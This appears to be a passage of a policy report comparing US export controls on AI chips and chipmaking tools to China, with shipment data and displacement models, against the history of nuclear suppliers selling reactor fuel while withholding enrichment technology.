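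China could get some spare parts by dismantling other scanners. If SMIC's advanced production needs only a few dozen machines out of more than 300, it could strip the rest for parts for years, though production of ordinary chips would fall. A permanent shutdown of accelerator production is therefore unlikely. Yields would more plausibly fall and become less predictable for a time, then partly recover as Chinese engineers learned to maintain the scanners.

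The resulting loss of accelerators would depend on memory supply. In the earlier example, a drop in yield from 40 to 30 per cent cuts the number of packaged processors from 576,000 to 432,000, but Huawei still finishes 300,000 accelerators because it has no HBM for more. If CXMT were already making enough HBM for all the processors, the same drop would reduce Huawei's output by 144,000 accelerators a year. CXMT's scanners would also need servicing, so a ban covering its factories might prolong the HBM shortage.

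A complete servicing ban could also reduce ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and its operating income by 16 to 17 per cent, its finance chief has warned. The current version of the MATCH Act would instead require permission for servicing, so officials could let ASML's technicians keep working at factories that make ordinary chips but withdraw them from SMIC's advanced lines. SMIC could respond by moving scanners between ordinary and advanced lines, and officials would need to detect those moves.

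## Whether imported chips slow China's own chipmaking

Huang talks as if every chip Nvidia cannot sell in China becomes a sale for Huawei, while opponents of chip sales say Huawei already sells everything it can make. Which side is right depends on how short of chips China is and whether buyers will accept Chinese ones.

### When an import replaces a Chinese chip

Suppose Chinese companies want 100 accelerators and Chinese factories can make 30. If the companies import 40, they will buy all 30 domestic chips as well and still be 30 short. Huawei and its Chinese competitors lose no sales until imports pass 70. After that, each extra import leaves one domestic chip unsold.

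This assumes that a company unable to get an Nvidia chip will take a Chinese one. Some may prefer to wait for the next Nvidia shipment. Allowing for them,

domestic sales = K or D − M − H, whichever is smaller

where K is the number of chips Chinese factories can make, D is total demand, M is imports and H is the demand of buyers who hold out for a foreign chip.

| Imports | Demand holding out for Nvidia | Domestic chips sold | Domestic sales lost |
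|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 85 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 40 | 45 | 15 | 15 |

In the last row, Chinese chipmakers lose half their sales even though China has a shortage. Imports cause this loss only if buyers are waiting because they expect more imported chips. If those buyers would go without chips under a complete ban, the ban would not help Huawei.

The effect also depends on what the imported chips are used for. Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026) points out that a company can develop a model on Nvidia chips and answer some of its users' questions on Chinese ones. Suppose 40 of the 100 units of demand are for training models and 60 are for running them, and Chinese chips are good enough only for running them. Forty imported chips used for training displace no Chinese chips. If companies use all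 40 to run models instead, they displace 10 Chinese chips, because only 30 units of that demand were unmet. So the H20, which suits running models, may have competed with Huawei's chips more directly than an H200 in a research laboratory does. Chinese officials seem to want companies to split the work this way. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, cites reports that officials told AI companies to run models on Chinese chips while considering whether to allow H200s for advanced research.

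Imports can also lower Huawei's revenue without reducing the number of chips it sells. If Chinese chipmakers could charge 12 a chip with no imports but only 9 with 40 imported chips on the market, their revenue from 30 chips would fall from 360 to 270. They would have a quarter less to spend on the next design, but would process as many wafers and learn as much from making them.

If Chinese capacity doubled to 60 and demand stayed at 100, imports would start displacing Chinese chips at 40 instead of 70. Chip sales therefore hurt Huawei more as its production grows, and the tool controls are meant to prevent that growth.

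### Shipments since 2022

Washington has changed what Nvidia may sell to China several times since 2022, but the first two changes barely interrupted supply. Nvidia replaced each banned chip with a weaker one, and its Chinese revenue almost tripled from 2022 to 2024, according to The Wire China, an online magazine. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21 to 13 per cent over the same period because sales elsewhere grew faster. Those years therefore provide little evidence of what Chinese chipmakers do when imports stop.

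The H20 ban of April 2025 was a sharper break. Washington reversed it within months, but Beijing then discouraged companies from buying the chip. The Associated Press's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports that Beijing was steering buyers to domestic chips by the time Trump approved the H200. Huang told the agency that Nvidia had held about 95 per cent of the market before the controls, but he didn't say how he measured it.

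Baptista and Pan reported more recent figures from the research firm IDC in the Reuters article *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. All the 2025 figures in this table except Huawei's shipments are calculated backward from IDC's growth rates.

| Accelerators shipped in China | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 1.21 million (64%) | 678,000 (34%) |
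| Huawei | more than 300,000 (about 16%) | 572,000 (28%) |
| All others | about 390,000 (20%) | about 758,000 (38%) |
| Total | about 1.9 million | 2.008 million |

Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000, while Huawei's rose by up to 270,000 and other companies' by about 370,000. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, had 7 per cent of the market, Cambricon 5 per cent, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 per cent and Hygon 3 per cent. Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks shipped more than a year earlier.

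The increase in Chinese companies' shipments looks like what Huang warned of, but greater supply could also explain it. If Huawei was already selling every chip it made in early 2025, it shipped more because it got more processors and memory, and would have done so even with Nvidia in the market. If it had unsold chips, buyers cut off from Nvidia may have taken them. IDC's totals fit both explanations. Huawei raised prices during 2026, which suggests a shortage, although more expensive memory was partly responsible. Extra H200s in those months would therefore probably have displaced few Chinese chips.

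The totals have other weaknesses. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted or whether it included smuggled ones. Few of the 678,000 can have been licensed H200s, because the head of BIS still described H200 exports as minimal in July. Some may have been much weaker chips, such as the RTX Pro that Nvidia launched for Chinese factories and workstations in July 2025. IDC's Huawei figure for the first half of 2025 is also higher than the US government's production estimate for the whole year, so it may include older stock or weaker models. That half-year covers more than three months before the H20 ban and less than three after it, which makes the ban's effect on orders harder to see.

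A large delivery of H200s would have been a better test. Exame, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong in early November 2026 for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland in bulk. That is more than Huawei shipped in six months. The figure is somewhat uncertain. Nvidia's Chinese sales in the previous quarter were $2.4 billion, which would be only $4,000 a chip if they covered all 600,000, far too little for an H200, so most of the chips had probably not yet counted as sales. Nvidia stopped shipping on or before 17 November, so Chinese chipmakers have still not had to compete with large numbers of H200s.

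IDC forecast that shipments of graphics processors, the category that includes Nvidia's chips, would fall 9 per cent in 2026, while total accelerator shipments would grow 19 per cent. Since graphics processor shipments had fallen 26 per cent in the first half, IDC must have expected a stronger second half. Nvidia's halt may have made that forecast wrong.

### Software

An imported chip can slow the spread of Huawei's software even when it takes no sales from Huawei. With 40 imports in the earlier example, 40 of the 70 new chips run Nvidia's CUDA. With no imports, all 30 new chips run Huawei's CANN or another Chinese system, and developers who want new computing power must learn it. The real difference is smaller because Chinese companies already own many Nvidia chips and can keep writing software for them.

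Rhodium Group expected Chinese companies to go on investing in Huawei's software, in case of another ban, even while they bought Nvidia chips. Their reasoning can be written as a simple test. Adapting software in advance is worthwhile when

p × L > S

where p is the chance of losing access to Nvidia chips, L is the loss if that happens to a company that has not prepared, and S is the cost of switching. If an unprepared company would lose 10 million yuan and switching costs 3 million, switching pays once the chance of a cutoff exceeds 30 per cent. Selling China another batch of chips does little to lower p when Washington has just banned a chip and allowed it again within four months. An unpredictable policy may give CUDA less protection than a steady one that allows fewer sales.

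Switching to Chinese chips also seems to be getting easier. DeepSeek failed to train a model on Huawei chips in 2025, but Exame reports that DeepSeek has since published tools for running calculations and moving data between chips on Huawei's Ascend 950. Other developers can build on these tools instead of starting from scratch. Bresnick adds that Zhipu AI, another Chinese company, has released a model trained on domestic chips.

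Cloud companies can handle the switch away from Nvidia's chips for their customers. Alibaba has ordered chips from Nvidia but also designs its own, called Zhenwu, which it rents out through its cloud. By August 2026, more than 650 outside customers were using them, Exame reports. Alibaba adapts the software itself, so customers who rent a finished service do not have to choose or install a chip, and Nvidia's CUDA software does little to keep them on Nvidia's chips.

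These examples show that Chinese developers can move away from CUDA, but not how many are doing so. DeepSeek and Alibaba also have far more engineers to spare than a typical customer. For smaller companies that run their own servers, a supply of Nvidia chips could still delay the move by years.

### Subsidies and state purchasing

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) makes the common argument that a shortage encourages Chinese investment. It accepts that Huawei was already investing, but argues that the company will invest more if a lack of American chips gives it a larger market at home and abroad. It therefore favours selling China capable chips, but not the best ones.

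Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks stricter controls would now add little to China's efforts to make its own chips. Beijing decided more than a decade ago that its dependence on foreign chips was dangerous, and it is still putting tens of billions of dollars into its chip industry. It knows that Washington could cut off supplies at any time, so a period of freer sales gives it no reason to stop. He describes China's policy as buying foreign chips while funding domestic ones.

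They disagree about how much investment in Chinese chipmaking depends on sales. Imports could discourage a private investor from financing a chip factory by reducing the number of chips it would sell. A government worried about being cut off may pay for the factory anyway. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* is closer to Brookings' position, arguing that the controls have made China's campaign to produce its own chips more urgent and better coordinated. Even if the controls as a whole had that effect, selling H200s now might make no difference to the campaign, because Beijing is unlikely to forget the earlier bans.

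The state can also guarantee Chinese chipmakers a market. Bresnick reports that Beijing has told data-centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers. In the earlier example, with only 30 domestic chips available, that rule would keep imports below 30, well below the 70 at which displacement begins. Huawei would sell every chip it made, however many exports Washington allowed. Companies that wanted more Nvidia chips would also benefit from Huawei's success, because each extra Chinese chip they bought would let them import another.

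A sliding scale tied to Chinese chips would give the government a similar interest, as Rhodium Group warned. Suppose the limit is always 10 per cent above the best Chinese chip, and China makes 30 chips a year and imports 40:

| | Performance of each Chinese chip | Compute from 30 Chinese chips | Compute from 40 imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 1.0 | 30 | 44 |
| After it, with a sliding scale | 1.5 | 45 | 66 |
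| After it, with a fixed limit | 1.5 | 45 | 44 |

With the sliding scale, China gains 37 units of compute from its subsidy, 22 of them from Nvidia. With a fixed limit, it gains only 15. Huawei alone might not welcome a policy that brings in a stronger competitor each time Huawei succeeds, but Beijing can protect the company with purchasing rules and still import the better chips. Rhodium concludes that companies would keep backing Chinese chips unless Washington removed its controls completely, which Rhodium thinks is unlikely.

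### What earlier controls did to Chinese research

Economists have tested whether export controls make Chinese companies innovate more, mostly with data from before October 2022. They usually compare companies hit by a control with similar companies that were not:

effect = (change at affected companies) − (change at comparison companies)

The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

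*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of these studies. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials removed 18 after weighing their military value, how much of them America exported and whether China could buy them elsewhere. Using data up to 2013, Liu and colleagues compared companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the removed ones.

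Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent relative to the comparison group. Imports from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent, so suppliers in other countries only partly filled the gap. Research spending at the affected companies rose by 49.1 per cent and patent applications by 41.3 per cent, but their sales fell by 3.4 per cent. Among Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, patent applications related to those goods rose by 361 per cent, but from a base of only about 0.02 applications per company a year, an increase of 0.07.

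The result for research spending is less secure than the result for patents. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected company with a closely similar one, the increase in patenting remained statistically significant but the increase in spending did not. They also had to identify suppliers from 2014 tax records and assume that the same companies had been selling to each other years earlier.

*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), matched companies on the Entity List with unlisted ones in the same sector that had similar patent records. Listing reduced patent applications by 9.9 per cent, or 14 per cent after adjusting for quality. The whole decline came from companies that had worked with American inventors, and companies without such partners increased their patenting overall. The finding is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a chip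 ban, since a company can buy H200s without doing any research with Americans.

Two other papers found gains among publicly traded companies. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, which covers companies on China's mainland stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022, reports that companies applied for more patents and spent more on research after being added to the Entity List. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that research intensity rose by 16.58 per cent the next year. Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of sales. If it does here, a fall in sales of about 14 per cent would produce the same rise without any extra spending. Companies big enough to be publicly traded may also find it easier to raise money for research than the wider group Cao and colleagues studied.

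Some effects reached companies that were not targets. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* found that when a Chinese company joined the Entity List, its Chinese suppliers' shares gained 3.48 per cent more than expected and its American suppliers' shares lost 2.93 per cent. It also found that state-owned companies led the increase in Chinese innovation, whereas private companies led the increase that Liu and colleagues measured. American companies filed 12 to 40 per cent fewer patents in China in restricted fields than in other fields, according to *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025). Patents disclose technical details, so Chinese engineers may have had less American work to learn from.

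A ban on Nvidia's chips puts Huawei in roughly the position of Liu and colleagues' domestic suppliers, since Huawei makes the product that Chinese buyers can no longer import. Tool controls put SMIC in the position of the importers that lost their supplies. The 2007 study found more patenting in both groups, but a patent application doesn't show that a company can make a working accelerator. None of these papers measured chip output or yield, and none tested what happens when sales resume. A company that has already paid to develop a substitute might not abandon it when the foreign product becomes available again.

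### Separating chip controls from tool controls

The rules of 7 October 2022 restricted both chips and the tools to make them. Chip controls reduce imports, which can leave more customers for Huawei. Tool controls reduce the number of chips Huawei and other Chinese companies can make. Huawei's shipments depend on both, and also on its loss of TSMC as a supplier, the restrictions on high-bandwidth memory, Chinese subsidies and a worldwide rush to buy AI chips. So we can't tell from the rise in its shipments, from about 300,000 chips to 572,000, how many it would have sold under only one of the controls.

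AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that without the tool controls, SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Chinese factories could then have met much more of the demand, so imports would have displaced Chinese chips much sooner. Supporters of chip sales could have been right about displacement in that case, but Washington would have had far less control over China's supply.

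The H20 ban of 2025 came closest to testing chip controls alone, because Washington left its main restrictions on chipmaking machines unchanged during the ban. But from May to July, Washington also required licences for chip-design software, which Chinese chip designers use. The ban lasted four months, which was long enough for buyers to change their orders and for prices to move, but far too short for anyone to build a factory in response.

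## How nuclear suppliers sold reactor fuel and withheld enrichment

The controls on chips and chipmaking tools are only a few years old, and the US government keeps changing them. For about half a century, nuclear suppliers have sold reactor fuel while withholding the enrichment technology used to make it, so there is a longer record of how buyers respond. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors and uranium bombs depend on, above the 0.7 per cent found in nature.

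### Reactor grade and weapons grade

Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to 85 per cent or more, according to SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)*. Belfer Center's *The Iran War* puts the minimum for even a theoretical uranium explosive at close to 20 per cent, so nobody can make a bomb from reactor fuel without enriching it further. A country that buys its fuel can therefore run reactors for decades without holding uranium fit for a weapon.

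A country that owns an enrichment plant can make reactor fuel and, with the same type of machine, continue enriching the uranium to 90 per cent uranium-235. The plant turns uranium into a gas and splits it into two streams, one slightly richer in uranium-235 and one slightly poorer (IEER, 2004). Each split raises the concentration only slightly, so the gas passes through many machines in succession.

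Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU):

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. If the plant leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste, producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes about 193 SWU. The table shows how much of that work is already done at each stage, assuming the plant recycles leftover uranium from the later stages.

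| Enriched to | Share of the work to 90% already done | SWU still needed per kilogram of 90% uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 69% | 59 |
| 4% | 74% | 50 |
| 5% | 78% | 43 |
| 20% | 92% | 16 |
| 60% | 98% | 4 |

According to NTI's *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), enriching uranium to 5 per cent takes about 70 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. The exact share depends on assumptions about the waste, but most of the work comes early because only about 7 in 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. Starting with 1,000 atoms, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms to reach 4 per cent, leaving 7 in 175, but only about 167 more to reach 90 per cent.

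Fuelling a reactor for a year also takes far more enrichment than making a bomb. A large reactor that uses 20 tonnes of 4 per cent fuel a year needs about 105,000 SWU. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and producing that from natural uranium takes about 5,400 SWU. So a plant just big enough to fuel one reactor could instead make material for about 20 bombs a year.

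An enrichment plant too small to fuel a power reactor can still be dangerous. The 2015 nuclear deal let Iran enrich uranium with about 5,000 first-generation centrifuges, which could probably produce no more than 5,000 SWU a year. That is about 5 per cent of what the reactor in this example needs, but close to the amount needed to make a bomb.

Selling fuel also carries some risk. A buyer with a secret enrichment plant could start from the fuel and skip about three-quarters of the enrichment work needed for a weapon. It would first have to take the fuel rods apart and turn the uranium back into a gas, and inspectors count the rods. Selling fuel while withholding enrichment works best if suppliers are confident that the buyer has no hidden plant.

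### What the NPT allows

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does not divide fuel from enrichment, though people often describe the split as part of the treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting of nuclear material. Article IV of UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which does not mention enrichment, refers to an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of nuclear equipment, materials and knowledge.

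Governments disagree about what this silence means, and Pandey (2026), in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the Inalienable Right to Nuclear*, calls it unfortunate that the article leaves such things unspecified. Iran argues that a right to nuclear energy must include making the fuel. Its reading is supported by the fact that Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium as NPT members without nuclear weapons. American governments have usually replied that the treaty creates no right to enrich and obliges nobody to sell the equipment, and it is hard to turn a general duty to exchange technology into a duty to sell any particular machine.

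### The suppliers' rules after 1974

The United States had guarded its enrichment technology since the 1940s, but suppliers had no common rule when India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. India, which had not joined the NPT, made the plutonium for the test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel as a reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant separates it from the spent fuel. Since the test, suppliers have treated enrichment and reprocessing together because each can produce material for a bomb.

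The main nuclear exporters began meeting in London in 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). They agreed on guidelines in 1977, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, and sent them to the IAEA in letters dated 11 January 1978. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978) lists the United States, the Soviet Union, France and Japan among the senders, so the policy had support on both sides of the Cold War from the start.

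The guidelines asked suppliers to "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment plants, but did not ban the sales. They also asked suppliers to encourage buyers to accept a plant with foreign or multinational participation instead of a purely national one. A buyer had to agree not to enrich above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent. The version the IAEA (2003) published 25 years later still had much the same wording on restraint.

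In March 1978 the United States went further with its Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. Buyers without nuclear weapons had to put all their nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards, including those that used no American equipment. New cooperation agreements, called 123 agreements after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, had to give the United States a veto over enriching or reprocessing the material it supplied.

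The 1978 law also required the president to negotiate an international fuel authority, which would guarantee fuel to countries that accepted full safeguards and built no new enrichment or reprocessing plants under their own control. The authority never came into being, so buyers faced the restrictions without the promised guarantee.

President George W. Bush revived the idea in February 2004, after A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, was exposed for selling centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor in the 1970s. In a speech at the National Defense University, Bush proposed that exporters guarantee fuel at reasonable cost to countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. He also proposed that the NSG refuse to sell equipment for either process to any country that did not already have a full-scale, working plant.

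Bush's test would have permanently divided countries by what they happened to own in 2004. Several members disliked that, including some that had their own uranium and wanted to keep the option of enriching it. The group spent years arguing over conditions that any country could in principle meet. *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment Reprocessing Technology* lists the choices at that stage. Members could persuade countries individually to give up enrichment, keep pressing for the draft "clean text", adopt only its objective criteria, or leave the existing rule unchanged.

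The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted new criteria for transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology in June 2011, reproduced by the Turkish think tank EDAM (2012). Suppliers "should not authorise" a transfer unless the buyer meets all of them. The buyer must belong to the NPT and comply fully with it, must not be the subject of an IAEA report of a serious safeguards breach, and must have effective export controls and adequate security. It must also have accepted either the Additional Protocol, which lets IAEA inspectors look for undeclared activities, or an approved regional substitute. The substitute was included for Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other.

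Even a buyer that qualifies is supposed to get the equipment in a form it cannot copy, often called a black box. The Nuclear Suppliers Group kept the criteria in its July 2023 guidelines. But the guidelines are a political commitment that each member applies through its own export law, and no outside body can overrule a government that licenses a sale that does not meet the criteria.

### Buyers whose supply failed

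In the early 1970s almost every reactor operator outside the Soviet bloc depended on the United States for enrichment. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission concluded that existing orders would use up its plants' capacity, so it stopped signing new contracts and made some earlier foreign contracts conditional. Customers had broken no rules, but the US failure to build enough capacity affected them in much the same way as a political cutoff would have.

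European governments were already building alternatives. Urenco, owned by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, was developing centrifuges, and France was leading a group called Eurodif that would build a large plant at Tricastin. The closure gave both of them customers, and the United States never recovered its near-monopoly.

Brazil had ordered its first power reactor, Angra 1, from the American company Westinghouse and expected American fuel for the reactors that would follow. But in June 1975 it made a deal with West Germany for up to eight reactors and the technology for enrichment and reprocessing. The Netherlands would not agree to export Urenco's centrifuges, so the Germans offered a jet-nozzle process instead. That process used a great deal of electricity, had never worked on a commercial scale, and never did so in Brazil. West German companies and their successors completed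 only one of the eight reactors.

The Brazilian navy started a separate centrifuge programme in the late 1970s, outside safeguards, and the government announced in 1987 that it had succeeded. Brazil's military rulers wanted the technology for its own sake, the navy wanted fuel for a submarine, and Argentina had a rival programme. American unreliability also played a part, because the order-book closure gave the military rulers a respectable civilian reason for the programme.

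Brazil took much longer to make the fuel in quantity than to learn how to make it. World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* describes a first phase at Brazil's Resende plant that ran until 2023 and aimed to supply 70 per cent of the needs of one reactor, Angra 1. The second phase is meant to cover all three Angra reactors by 2037, which would make Brazil self-sufficient in enrichment 62 years after its deal with West Germany.

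India lost its supply of American reactor fuel for political reasons. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States had promised to fuel two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, for 30 years. A 1978 US law required safeguards on all of India's nuclear activities, and India refused, pointing out that the original contract contained no such condition. President Jimmy Carter pushed through two more shipments in 1980 over the objections of the US nuclear regulator. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

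American officials could fairly blame the problem on India's bomb test. Other buyers were worried because a new law had changed the terms of an old contract. Tarapur kept running, at first on French fuel and later on Chinese and Russian fuel. India remembered the episode when it negotiated a new agreement with Washington in 2007, and obtained American support for a strategic fuel reserve to last the lifetime of its imported reactors.

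Iran's grievance concerns Eurodif. In the mid-1970s the Shah's government lent $1 billion to the French atomic energy commission for the Tricastin plant. It also bought an indirect stake of about 10 per cent, which entitled it to part of the output. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new rulers cancelled most of the nuclear programme and stopped paying. When they later asked for uranium, France refused. The two sides settled the dispute over the loan in 1991, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant.

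Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that shares in foreign plants are worthless and that Iran must enrich at home. But Iran withdrew from the deal first. It was also buying centrifuge technology from Khan's network from 1987, several years before the settlement, and hid the work from inspectors. Both facts suggest mistrust of foreign suppliers was not its only motive. Still, owning part of the plant gave Iran no uranium, because the plant was in France and the French government could block deliveries.

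### Buyers that accepted

The United Arab Emirates made the clearest choice to rely on imports. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, it bound itself not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, a commitment American officials came to call the "gold standard". It then built four South Korean reactors at Barakah, all now operating. In 2012 it divided contracts for enriched uranium and related services among six foreign suppliers, so no single company or government can stop the plant.

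The Emirates had good reasons to accept. They had little uranium and no enrichment industry, and they wanted American approval and protection. An accompanying document promised them terms no less favourable than those the United States gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East, so if a neighbour gets permission to enrich, the Emirates can ask to renegotiate.

Iran has accepted foreign fuel without giving up enrichment. Russia took over the Bushehr reactor, which a West German company had abandoned after the revolution, and agreed in 2005 to supply its fuel and take back the spent fuel. Returning the spent fuel deprives Iran of the plutonium in it. Russia delivered the first load in the winter of 2007–08, after a payment dispute that many observers thought was really meant to put pressure on Iran over its nuclear programme. The reactor joined the grid in 2011.

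Bush said at the time that Iran did not need to enrich its own uranium because Russia was supplying fuel for the Bushehr reactor. Iran kept enriching, and by 2021 it had reached 60 per cent, far above the level Bushehr could use. The fuel sales met Iran's declared need but did not reduce its desire for enrichment technology. Their narrower achievement was that a reactor that could have become a source of plutonium has run on foreign fuel under safeguards.

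Dependence has sometimes given the supplier influence over the buyer. In the mid-1970s South Korea, which then had a secret weapons programme, planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened, among other things, to withdraw support for South Korea's civilian reactors, and South Korea dropped the purchase in 1976. Taiwan gave in to similar pressure over reprocessing. Both also relied on the United States for military protection, so it is hard to tell how much their dependence on nuclear supplies contributed.

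### South Korea and Saudi Arabia in 2026

South Korea is one of the world's leading reactor builders, but it imports all its enriched uranium. Under its agreement with the United States, it needs American consent to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel covered by the pact. It wants more freedom to do both, partly to secure its fuel supply and partly because its spent fuel is piling up. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the United States supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea.

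Progress since then has been slow. Delegations held their first talks in June 2026 and planned a second round for July, but by October they had not set a date, according to The Korea Times' *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement* (2026). South Korean officials hoped that a $200 billion investment package in the United States would speed up the talks. At the end of October, a senior presidential official said they were still on hold (The Korea Times, *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action*, 2026). The same talks cover fuel for South Korea's planned nuclear-powered submarines, which makes any new right to enrich more sensitive.

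A US official in Seoul told reporters that month that there were opportunities to collaborate on enrichment and reprocessing but "a lot of issues" to work through, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*. The official also described Korean companies as all but essential to American plans for new reactors (Park, 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*). South Korea can ask for more than the Emirates could in 2009 because it has skills that the United States lacks.

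Seoul can also point to Saudi Arabia. The Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) argued that American willingness to consider Saudi enrichment strengthened South Korea's claim to better terms. The comparison is awkward for Washington because South Korea has accepted the Additional Protocol and Saudi Arabia has not.

Saudi Arabia once seemed likely to follow the Emirates. In 2008 it said in a non-binding memorandum that it intended to rely on international fuel markets instead of enriching uranium, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. Its energy minister now says the kingdom aims for the full fuel cycle, using its own uranium deposits, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi-US Nuclear Cooperation Anchors Kingdom’s Economic, Industrial Transformation* reports. Crown Prince Mohammed bin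 Salman has said that Saudi Arabia would have to get a nuclear weapon if Iran did.

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 30-year nuclear agreement in July 2026, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) presents as the start of a multibillion-dollar partnership. The agreement does not permit Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium, but it sets up a two-year joint study of whether enrichment there would make commercial sense. A favourable result could lead to a plant limited to 5 per cent enrichment. A second study would consider enrichment to just under 20 per cent for advanced reactors, according to FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026).

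That second step matters because once uranium is enriched to 20 per cent, only 8 per cent of the work of enriching it to 90 per cent remains. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, describes a possible arrangement in which Americans would build and run the enrichment plant on Saudi soil and keep the technology from Saudi staff. She doubts that they could prevent leaks or protect the site in a war. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology under a nuclear cooperation agreement of this kind.

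Specialists disagree about how much control Washington would keep. One contributor to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean* thinks Washington would have an effective veto, because the agreement largely ties Saudi Arabia to American suppliers and leaves the decision on enrichment to a future administration. Another fears that Saudi Arabia could divert uranium enriched to 20 per cent to a hidden plant. The veto may also expire after 10 years. Davenport cites a Wall Street Journal report that the kingdom will then be free to pursue enrichment alone or with another country, if the study's conclusion is against enrichment.

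The Saudi agreement's inspection terms are weaker than the American norm. A special arrangement would give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) extra access to sites connected with the agreement, but would not let it look for undeclared sites elsewhere. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which opposes the deal, counts 51 countries covered by American agreements that have the Additional Protocol in force and two that do not. The Center on Global Energy Policy says that transferring enrichment technology would violate the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines unless Saudi Arabia accepted further measures. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, has called the inspection terms satisfactory.

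The agreement had not taken effect as of 4 December 2026 but was expected to later that month, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). Senate Democrats were preparing a vote to block it, but both chambers would have to pass the measure before the review period ended in mid-December, and Trump could veto it, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns*. If the agreement is not blocked, the two governments must still exchange letters before it takes effect. Trump has suggested withholding his until Saudi Arabia recognises Israel, according to Jewish Insider's *Merkley, Markey move to force vote on Saudi nuclear deal* (2026).

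The administration's main defence is that Saudi Arabia would otherwise buy from China or Russia. FDD replies that there is no public evidence that either has offered the kingdom enrichment, and that they may start offering it to other countries if Washington offers it. Senator Ed Markey predicts that the Emirates, Egypt and Turkey will demand terms at least as good as Saudi Arabia's. His case is strong for the Emirates, whose 2009 terms entitle them to ask for the same.

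### Fuel held in reserve

After Bush's speech, several governments tried to make the offer of fuel more believable by setting some aside:

| Reserve | Enriched uranium | Available since |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's reserve at Angarsk, released at the IAEA's request | 120 tonnes | 2010 |
| American Assured Fuel Supply | about 230 tonnes | 2011 |
| IAEA bank at Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan | 90 tonnes | 2019 |

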